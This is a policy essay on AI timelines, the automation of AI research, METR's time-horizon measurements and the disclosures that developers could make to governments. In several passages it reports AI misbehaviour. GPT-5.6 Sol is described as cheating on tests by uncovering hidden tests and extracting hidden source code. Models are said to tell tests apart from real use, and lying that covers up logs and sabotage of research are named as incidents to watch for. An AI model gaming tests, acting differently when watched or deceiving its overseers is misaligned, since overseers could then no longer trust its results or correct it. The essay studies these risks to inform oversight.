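Some evidence suggests that panels have been too cautious about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted how long a software task AI would complete reliably by the end of 2026, and a new model came close to their median before the survey had closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent test results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier,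 but it's unclear by how much, because faster progress on tests may not bring AGI forward by the same amount. Nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly, since the question has never been resolved.

Extrapolating a trend doesn't require asking for opinions, but the result depends on which trend someone chooses. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations which suggest that by mid-2028 AI will carry out research projects lasting months. These assume that the length of task AI can complete will keep doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of three months takes about six doublings, which would take a year and a half at that rate, or three and a half years at the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months.

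Progress could also turn out slower or faster than the trend. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text after 2028 to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress, although developers increasingly train models on AI-generated data. Alexander mentions a worldwide shortage of computing power around the same year. He also thinks AI might accelerate its own development, which would make progress faster than the trend.

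Insiders know things outsiders don't, but they also have reasons to believe in rapid progress. Their company's value depends on it, and people who expect it are more likely to take the job. They may also generalise too readily from their own work. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of Anthropic's staff said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. AI is unusually good at software, so gains there may be a poor guide to nursing or construction. However, in 2025 Amodei moved his own forecast to a later date, so insiders don't always move their forecasts earlier.

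It would help to know how much of the difference between insiders and outsiders comes from what insiders can see. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in both groups. So the two groups seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and evidence from inside the companies could help resolve this disagreement.

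### How high the probability has to be

The premise can hold even if transformative AI probably won't arrive within five years. In the worked example from the previous section, each 10 percentage points of probability that it arrives in years one to five adds 0.15 to the gross value of starting now. Ignoring the other periods, a probability of about 13% would cover the allowance of 0.2 for false alarms, but not the cost of the monitoring itself. If the loss averted were ten times larger, about 1.3% would be enough to cover that allowance.

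How high the probability must be therefore depends on the cost of the measure and the size of the possible loss. For inexpensive measures such as record-keeping, a chance of about one in ten within five years is substantial enough. Justifying extraordinary spending because AI is coming soon requires either a higher probability or a very large possible loss.

A median date decades away is compatible with a chance of this size. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but also a 10% chance that they would do so by 2027. A minister who read only an accurate headline that researchers expected such machines in 24 years would miss the 10% chance of their arriving within about four.

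Not every forecast supports this modest version of the premise. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts may well put the chance of AGI by 2031, under a demanding definition, below 10%. But their answers about AI's impact by 2040 suggest that they take very large changes seriously, and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave near-term arrival a higher chance even though their question also covered physical tasks. On this evidence, a chance of around one in ten that transformative AI arrives within five years seems defensible, but a confident prediction that it will does not.

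AI's social effects may also come years after the capabilities that cause them. Alexander estimates a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance that it would be doing so within ten. This delay would give governments more time to respond to unemployment. It would help less with a cyberattack or an intelligence explosion inside a company, because neither requires most employers to have adopted AI.

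Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners spend less effort on precise probabilities and more on scenarios that are plausible, important and hard to prepare for. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. This is sensible advice for contingency planning, but probabilities still matter when a government has to decide whether to hire ten inspectors or a thousand.

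### Whether AI research could accelerate itself

Much of the disagreement about the next few years concerns what would happen if AI automated AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about timelines, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies were. One of the most common worries among the interviewees was that progress would speed up out of public view.

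METR (2025), an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, noted that people still disagree considerably about what measurements of AI's performance on research tasks imply. It worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight experts and ten superforecasters what acceleration they would predict if AI reached various hypothetical levels of ability.

Economists can make the dispute more precise. Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on those chips, but each further improvement becomes harder to find. The *returns to research effort*, written r, measure which effect is stronger.

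In the model that Chan and colleagues use, A is the quality of the software and c is a constant. λ describes how much extra research labour speeds up progress, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After full automation, the amount of research labour grows in proportion to A, which gives:

> growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β), with r = λ/β

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the growth rate rises as the software improves, and each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. If r equals 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

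Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill estimated r from historical data in three subfields of AI research and obtained central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling would take about 24% less time than the one before. If the first took four and a half months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months. If r were 0.8, with the same β and the same first doubling time, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the one before, and the tenth would take nearly 16 months.

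The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish between these futures. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting distinct authors on published papers, which is a poor measure of labour at companies that publish less and less.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Computing power grew rapidly during the period they cover, so some gains that appear to come from better ideas may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's initial training, which could make them too low. Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1, because AI progress will run into physical limits.

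Chan and colleagues say the estimates would improve with data on how companies divide research spending among human staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research. For example, suppose a company triples the number of AI systems doing research but keeps its experiment budget the same. If progress speeds up considerably, extra research labour is valuable even without more experiments. If progress hardly changes, experiments are probably the bottleneck, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone looks much less likely. Outsiders can't make this comparison because only the companies have the figures.

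Spending data could show whether sceptics or believers are closer to being right, so both should want it. It would not settle the whole dispute, though. Economists have tested their models on growth of a few per cent a year, and the models may fail at the speeds of an intelligence explosion. Some research tasks might also remain hard to automate, and nobody has good data on which ones.

### The case for slow change

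Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-known argument against short timelines in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between developing new AI methods, building products with them, and the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around it, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

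This argument is strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for AI research, since a developer can use an improved model on its next project almost immediately, without waiting for customers or regulators. Someone could therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the wider economy and still worry about what happens inside a few companies. But faster software research would not remove every delay. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI progress in fields such as biology may depend on slow and expensive feedback from the real world.

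Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless want governments to treat reducing uncertainty about AI as a policy goal in its own right. They think that compromise between the two views is difficult because a measure that helps if one is right may do harm if the other is. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies might seem prudent to someone who expects superintelligence, but it concentrates power and makes society less resilient if AI is a normal technology. Governments can avoid some of these mistakes by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI and where it fails. So although they reject the first premise, Narayanan and Kapoor support some of what its defenders want to do.

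They later wrote a joint statement with *AI 2027* authors, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The two sides agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial, and that governments must build the capacity to track and understand developments in the AI industry. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Like Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, the statement supports some visibility into AI development whatever the timelines, but it gives little guidance on how much to spend.

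People who expect slower progress have also shortened their timelines. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, observed in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that prominent sceptics now often talk about human-level AI in ten or twenty years, which would have been a bold prediction not long ago. Fifteen years is enough time for a government to try out a small testing team before expanding it. But the government would also need time to learn from its early mistakes, so it could not sensibly leave the first hiring to the 2030s.

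## What public tests reveal and where they stop

If governments could learn everything they need from tests of released models and other public information, the second premise would fail, and there would be little reason to pay for inspectors or reporting laws.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known public measure is a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what scores on existing tests meant in practice.

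METR starts with software tasks that a computer can mark, and times skilled people doing them. It then runs each model about eight times on every task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is:

> P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which it succeeds half the time), and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. That roughly fits Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours.

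The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model works. It also doesn't mean the model can do most things a person could do in that time, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He also objected that 50% is a low bar. On the curve above, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. How much this matters depends on the user. A 50% success rate may be enough for a hacker who can easily try again, but it won't be enough for a hospital.

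The figures below come from METR's January table (METR, 2026) and, for Claude Opus 4.6, from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR's later correction of a modelling error lowered recent values by up to 20%.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
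| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The measured growth rate of AI time horizons depends on the starting date and the set of tasks. METR found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. For the period since 2023, the older task set had given a doubling time of 165 days. The estimate fell to 131 mainly because METR had added, removed and revised tasks.

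### Why the scale ran out

The top of the confidence interval is about four times the bottom for the first three models in the table, and thirteen times for Claude Opus 4.6. METR can estimate a model's ability precisely only if the model fails some tasks and completes others, and by early 2026 too few tasks were hard enough for the best models to fail.

In January, METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". Only five tasks in the set were designed to take 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable.

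The interval is wide enough to be consistent with very different rates of AI improvement. Starting from GPT-5's 3.6 hours in August 2025, the leading model's time horizon would reach about 7 hours by February 2026 if it doubled every 196 days, and about 15 hours if it doubled every 89 days. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 contains both values. Over two years, however, the slower rate would multiply the horizon by about 13 and the faster one by almost 300.

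OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem in June 2026, because it often cheated. It sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and once extracted hidden source code containing information about the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports three very different scores for the model. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave a result far beyond the reliable range, which The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* puts at 270 hours.

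Counting cheating as failure seems fairer when measuring skill, but an official worried about models evading controls might care more about the cheating than about either number. METR relied instead on its own judgement that Sol was not far above the best existing models. It also had more access than a customer would, because OpenAI had given it the model's raw reasoning. Because that information was sensitive, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post reporting the results (METR, 2026).

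The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every horizon without changing the doubling time, but an error that grows with task difficulty would change it. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR introduced such an error by having stronger people attempt the harder tasks.

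The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizons of leading models rose from about 4 minutes to about 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, so part of that rise may come from the scale rather than from improvement in the models.

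METR released a new version on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of their account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

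Results were much weaker where a computer could not mark the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a scale based on staff opinions will be harder to extrapolate than one based on hours.

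### Other measures and how well they predict

Scores on other difficult tests have also risen quickly. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year. The best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take mathematicians hours or days, had risen from about 10% to about 25%. When FrontierMath's hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated. A public body that takes a year to design and approve a test may get only a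 few months' use from it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this by combining many tests into one number, which can keep rising after models max out any single test. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch AI scored that model at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, the horizon would have doubled every four months or slightly faster, close to the figure reported from METR's new tasks.

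The agreement is reassuring, but the two measures share a weakness. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, including the index, around when developers released the first reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. The paper cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are hard to check. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, but it is harder to reward good judgement.

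Public trends have often predicted the direction of the next result but underestimated its size. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were too cautious about software tasks in 2026, and so was Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR. She published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. By the following month, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the ones about software engineering already felt "much too conservative". In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, described a trend in the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, and newer models exceeded that trend.

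Forecasts were further off on what models can do without writing out their reasoning, which people who supervise a model often rely on reading. Researchers using data up to April 2026 predicted that the time horizon for tasks done without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The paper also gives a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour, because the test tasks were nearly too easy to measure the model's limit. Even 8 minutes would be ahead of the forecast, and a supervisor who had planned for 2028 would have over a year less to prepare.

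Some extrapolations were more accurate. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own capability index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's update reportedly found a similar figure, about a working week. Trends like these are good enough for planning budgets and staff, but they are less useful for anticipating a sudden jump, which is when a government would most want a warning.

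### How far public information goes

Many policy decisions involve models that people can already buy or download. A health ministry deciding whether to replace its hospitals' old software needs to know what attackers can do with these models. It can find out by testing them or paying someone to do so, without knowing how OpenAI's engineers spend their time.

Open-weight models are easier for outsiders to test because their developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with suitable computers can run the models, remove their safeguards and study their internal workings. Outsiders can also repeat a test years later, which is often impossible with closed models. When METR revised its tasks, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

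The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. If time horizons double about every four months, an open-weight model four months behind can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. The release of a powerful closed model therefore gives a few months' warning that criminals may have a similar model that they can use without any company monitoring them.

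Outsiders can also use data on spending and construction to estimate how much computing power the industry will have next year. Listed companies report their capital spending every quarter, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it needs land, permits and as much electricity as a city.

Public tests can even measure how well AI does some kinds of AI research. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR calculated each model's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. People spent very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models each had up to $10,000 per attempt, and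 their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

Models from autumn 2026 may do much better, and one contest is a narrow sample of research. But any university could run a similar test, so the case for special access shouldn't rest on the claim that outsiders know nothing about AI's research ability. Public testing may well be enough for decisions about defending against released models, and a government that hasn't yet paid for such testing has no good reason to start with inspectors.

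### What tests of released models miss

Public testing starts only when a company releases a model, so it misses what happens during internal deployment. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the recent acceleration in AI progress is visible only if you count companies' internal models.

Public figures can also support the wrong explanation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR examined the company's internal data and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The findings may be partly compatible, since spending covers more than computing power, but someone with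 only the public figures could not have checked METR's conclusion.

Tests can also overstate what models do in ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A computer marks the answers, which leaves little room for open-ended problems. The model doesn't have to work with or against anyone else, it rarely has to manage a limited resource, and its mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

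Data from inside the companies suggest how much public tests may overstate AI's performance in daily work. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures time, because a specialist may need as little as a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer does. If that accounts for a factor of ten, the tests still overstate performance three- or fourfold. Naam is right that the official charts are a poor guide to daily work, but he could show this only because OpenAI and Google had published their records. He criticises Anthropic for not releasing comparable data.

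It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its good results will give false reassurance. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but a more capable model may notice smaller clues. They could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work, but they would need records held by the developer and its customers.

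## What developers' records and outside inspections add

Public tests can't show which models a company's staff use before release, how much research those models do, or how often they misbehave. Companies' records contain some of this information, but nobody has measured the rest yet. Inspectors and reporting laws are worth paying for only if these facts are relevant to a decision and outsiders with access can find them.

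### How far ahead the companies are

A developer's own staff are usually the first to use its new models. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, that delay means the best internal model could complete tasks 1.7 to 4.8 times as long as the best public model can. If AI sped up research so much that the length doubled every two months, the same delay would raise the ratio to between 2.8 and 23. Outsiders would notice nothing until the next release, when they would see a sudden jump.

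Developers' staff already use AI models to build the next ones. Chan and colleagues quote what two companies told METR in early 2026. OpenAI said it used code-running agents to help train, evaluate and secure future models, and Google said its staff used AI in almost all work that involved writing code.

Writing code is only part of research, though. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same people, divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It notes that public tests mainly cover software engineering. Outsiders can therefore follow AI's progress in programming but have to guess how well it chooses ideas, while a company can see which tasks its researchers give to AI.

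Cotra raised the possibility in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a company well ahead of its competitors might also sell models only slightly better than theirs and keep its best ones for research, as *AI 2027* depicts. Public tests of its products would then reveal more about its competitors' progress than its own.

### Whether a company could build AGI in secret

Kokotajlo expects companies to become more secretive. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He predicts that the leaders of a project that achieves it will hide it for some months while they use it to build more powerful systems, because they will fear a public backlash, competitors racing to catch up and a government order to stop. But he expects them to tell the White House, because a president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already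 knew would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

In that situation, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the systems had the goals their developers intended, and almost nobody outside could check their reasoning. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely get it wrong. Even if they got it right, a tiny group would control systems that could help it take over the government.

He used to think openness would be worse, because announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now believes rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out even if the American public doesn't. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He wants companies to publish their internal test results once their models reach a certain level, and to let at least ten thousand outside researchers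 study the models they use internally.

There are good reasons to doubt that a company could keep such a large secret. The company would need tens of billions of dollars, and investors want to see customers and revenue. Hundreds of employees would notice that something extraordinary was happening, and some would talk. Close competitors would also pressure the company to release its best models. Kokotajlo himself accepts that secrecy would be difficult if training the system required millions of conversations with customers.

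Automation weakens some of these objections. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one developer's computing power could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers or more, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ now. A company could expand its research enormously without hiring anyone, and few people would need to know. From outside, a data centre full of AI researchers looks much the same as one that answers customers' questions, and the company could pay for the research by selling older models.

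A company is unlikely to hide the existence of AGI for years. It could much more easily hide the speed of its research for a few months, and if Kokotajlo's guess about the delay is right, companies already do something close to this. A delay of a few months would matter to a government that needs six months to respond.

Leaks can't reliably replace official information. Cotra thinks word of an intelligence explosion could well get out, but that rumours from parties in San Francisco don't influence policy in Washington or Brussels the way official, undisputed information does. After years of exaggerated claims about AI, an employee who announced that the explosion had begun would also be harder to believe, and officials would want figures.

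### Which figures to ask for

In the same interview, which Wiblin recorded on 20 October 2025, Cotra described the figures she would want. Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed fourteen measures in March 2026, and that September Chan and colleagues drew on them to list what reporting laws might cover.

The easiest figure to ask for is the best score that any internal model has reached on standard tests. Cotra would like companies to report it every three months for hacking, software engineering and autonomy, whether or not they are about to release anything. These reports would give early evidence of a widening gap between internal and public models, because a model must be able to do research before it can speed research up. Companies already publish such scores when they release a model, so reporting them would disclose little sensitive information. However, internal scores can reach the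 maximum just as public ones do, questions leak into training data, and a company can leave out the tests on which it did badly. Cotra doubts that scores alone would lead anyone to raise a warning.

Executives often announce what share of their company's code AI writes. Cotra would rather know what fraction of a company's code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. People can read only so much code in a day, so research can't become extremely fast until AI also does most of the reviewing. This fraction should therefore rise before an intelligence explosion, though perhaps not long before.

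AI could also be reviewing more changes because a company had become careless. To detect that, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest recording how often AI's work has defects, how serious they are, when they are found and how closely people reviewed the work. If AI reviews twice as many changes and the defect rate stays level, its reviews are probably adequate. That is uncertain, though, because the company's checks may be better at catching people's mistakes than AI's.

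A company could measure more directly whether research is getting faster by giving a new model to some teams before others and comparing how much they get done. When METR ran a trial of this kind with software developers, the developers took longer with AI than without it, though Cotra didn't expect that to remain true. Surveys are easier to run but less reliable, because people misjudge how much time they save and may forget to count tasks they no longer do at all. Surveys can still show whether AI helps safety teams as much as it helps the teams that make models more capable. Cotra calls a company finding that it is making discoveries faster a very late but very clear signal.

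A company's accounts might show automation sooner. As AI takes over work from people, more of the research budget should go to computing power, and more of that computing power should go to running AI systems. These figures would also help economists estimate r, the returns to research effort. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI systems for research.

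These accounts could mislead too, since a rise in chip prices would also increase computing's share of the budget. The number of researchers is an equally uncertain guide. People may become more valuable shortly before full automation, because the few tasks AI can't do delay everything else, so a company could be hiring researchers while automating their work.

Companies could also record which decisions they hand to AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose a short questionnaire for staff to complete whenever they approve a major training run or a release. Staff would report whether AI suggested the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. Companies would separately list what AI systems may do without human approval. Large changes in these records would probably come late, after AI had taken over most of the coding, but they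 would show how much harm a faulty system could do. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might play down AI's role to protect their reputations. Human sign-off would also be weak evidence of human control if people always agreed with the AI.

Records of internal incidents can help show whether a company can trust the systems doing its research. Cotra wants to know, for example, whether a model has ever lied about something important during real work and covered up the logs. Such incidents could be reported very early, because a model can misbehave long before it speeds up research. Incident counts can mislead, however. Better monitoring finds more incidents, so the count may rise while the models' behaviour improves, and a model that hides its behaviour well may lower the count. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore also suggest controlled exercises in which a company instructs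 a model to sabotage research and measures how often its oversight catches the attempt.

Nobody has said what level of any of these figures should cause concern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan, Padarath and their co-authors give no clear cut-off for excessive automation, and that Anthropic reports several measures but proposes no thresholds that would trigger limits. A minister who learned that AI's share of a company's research had risen from 26% to 40% would not know whether to act.

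### What the companies already publish

Frontier developers publish some figures voluntarily. Anthropic published figures in its report *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, both of which Chan and colleagues cite. Chan, Padarath and colleagues take Google's figures from its parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI published figures in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and in the launch post for GPT-5.6, which Cunningham and colleagues quote.

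| Company | What it measures | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | 26% in August 2026, up from 1% in March |
| Google | Share of new code that AI generated | 50%, in a 2026 report |
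| OpenAI | Whether it has an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | Reached, by its own measurements, in September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding | Grew 100-fold in the six months before the launch of GPT-5.6 |

The table does not show that Anthropic has automated more of its research than Google. Google counts new code and Anthropic counts approved code, the figures come from different months, and much of Google's code has nothing to do with AI research. Neither figure separates new training methods from routine tests.

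Anthropic's 26% figure is closer to what a government would want to know, but the figure depends on where the company draws the line between high-level supervision and closer involvement. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, as it acknowledges in the September post. To check the result, an outsider would need to get a sample of the work and rate it again.

OpenAI's research intern is a milestone, so it doesn't show how fast anything is changing, and it can be reached with a good deal of human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The hundredfold growth in the share of computing power used for internal coding is quoted without a starting point. The share must have begun at 1% or less, but it could have grown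 from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect a research budget, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would transform it.

Different measures of productivity also produce very different estimates. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers each merged roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Some of the difference may come from who answered and which models they used. But someone with only the line count could easily overestimate how much research has sped up.

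Cotra told 80,000 Hours that an AI company might not want to reveal how fast it was making discoveries, because a high rate would attract imitators and a low one would disappoint investors. Combining several companies' data into an anonymous industry figure would help only a little, since there are so few companies that people could guess whose results were whose.

Access to developers' records can help settle some of these questions, as it did when METR investigated what caused Anthropic's recent acceleration.

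### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI could do a large share of a company's research without causing an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI's contribution becomes large enough for progress to keep accelerating even if the company adds no staff, chips or other outside resources. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and in a simplified form of their model it requires:

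> r × a × b > 1

Here a is how much one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity, and b is how much the index rises as algorithms become more efficient. More efficient algorithms need less computing power to train a model of a given ability.

Cunningham and his co-authors estimate r from the growth of algorithmic efficiency and of research effort. They assume both have tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. They take b to be about 6.5, so a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if a is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. They put a at around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on what engineers say about their own productivity. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.6, well short of 1. But they see ample evidence that a has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in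 the near future.

The answer depends heavily on figures that the companies could supply. The assumed tripling of efficiency covers only the initial stage of training, and one estimate for the whole process is a tenfold gain each year. If we used that estimate and changed nothing else, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. But OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that research effort may now be growing much faster than Cunningham and his co-authors assume. If effort also grew tenfold each year, r would return to 1 and the threshold to 15%.

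Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. So the calculation is weak evidence about whether an explosion is near, but it's a good guide to what information outsiders should ask for. The most useful information includes how much computing power companies have used to train models since 2024, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

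Some of this information would cost little to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. If managers said that doubling the number of researchers would hardly help, a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably also limit what large numbers of AI systems could achieve as researchers. An experiment that randomly varied teams' staffing and computing power would be more convincing but much more expensive.

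The same data would test the sceptics' case. *Lossy self-improvement*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that models will become central to AI development but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. On this view, more of the work will be repetitive or wasted as companies add agents and computing power. A company that had doubled its number of agents several times could check whether each doubling achieved less than the one before.

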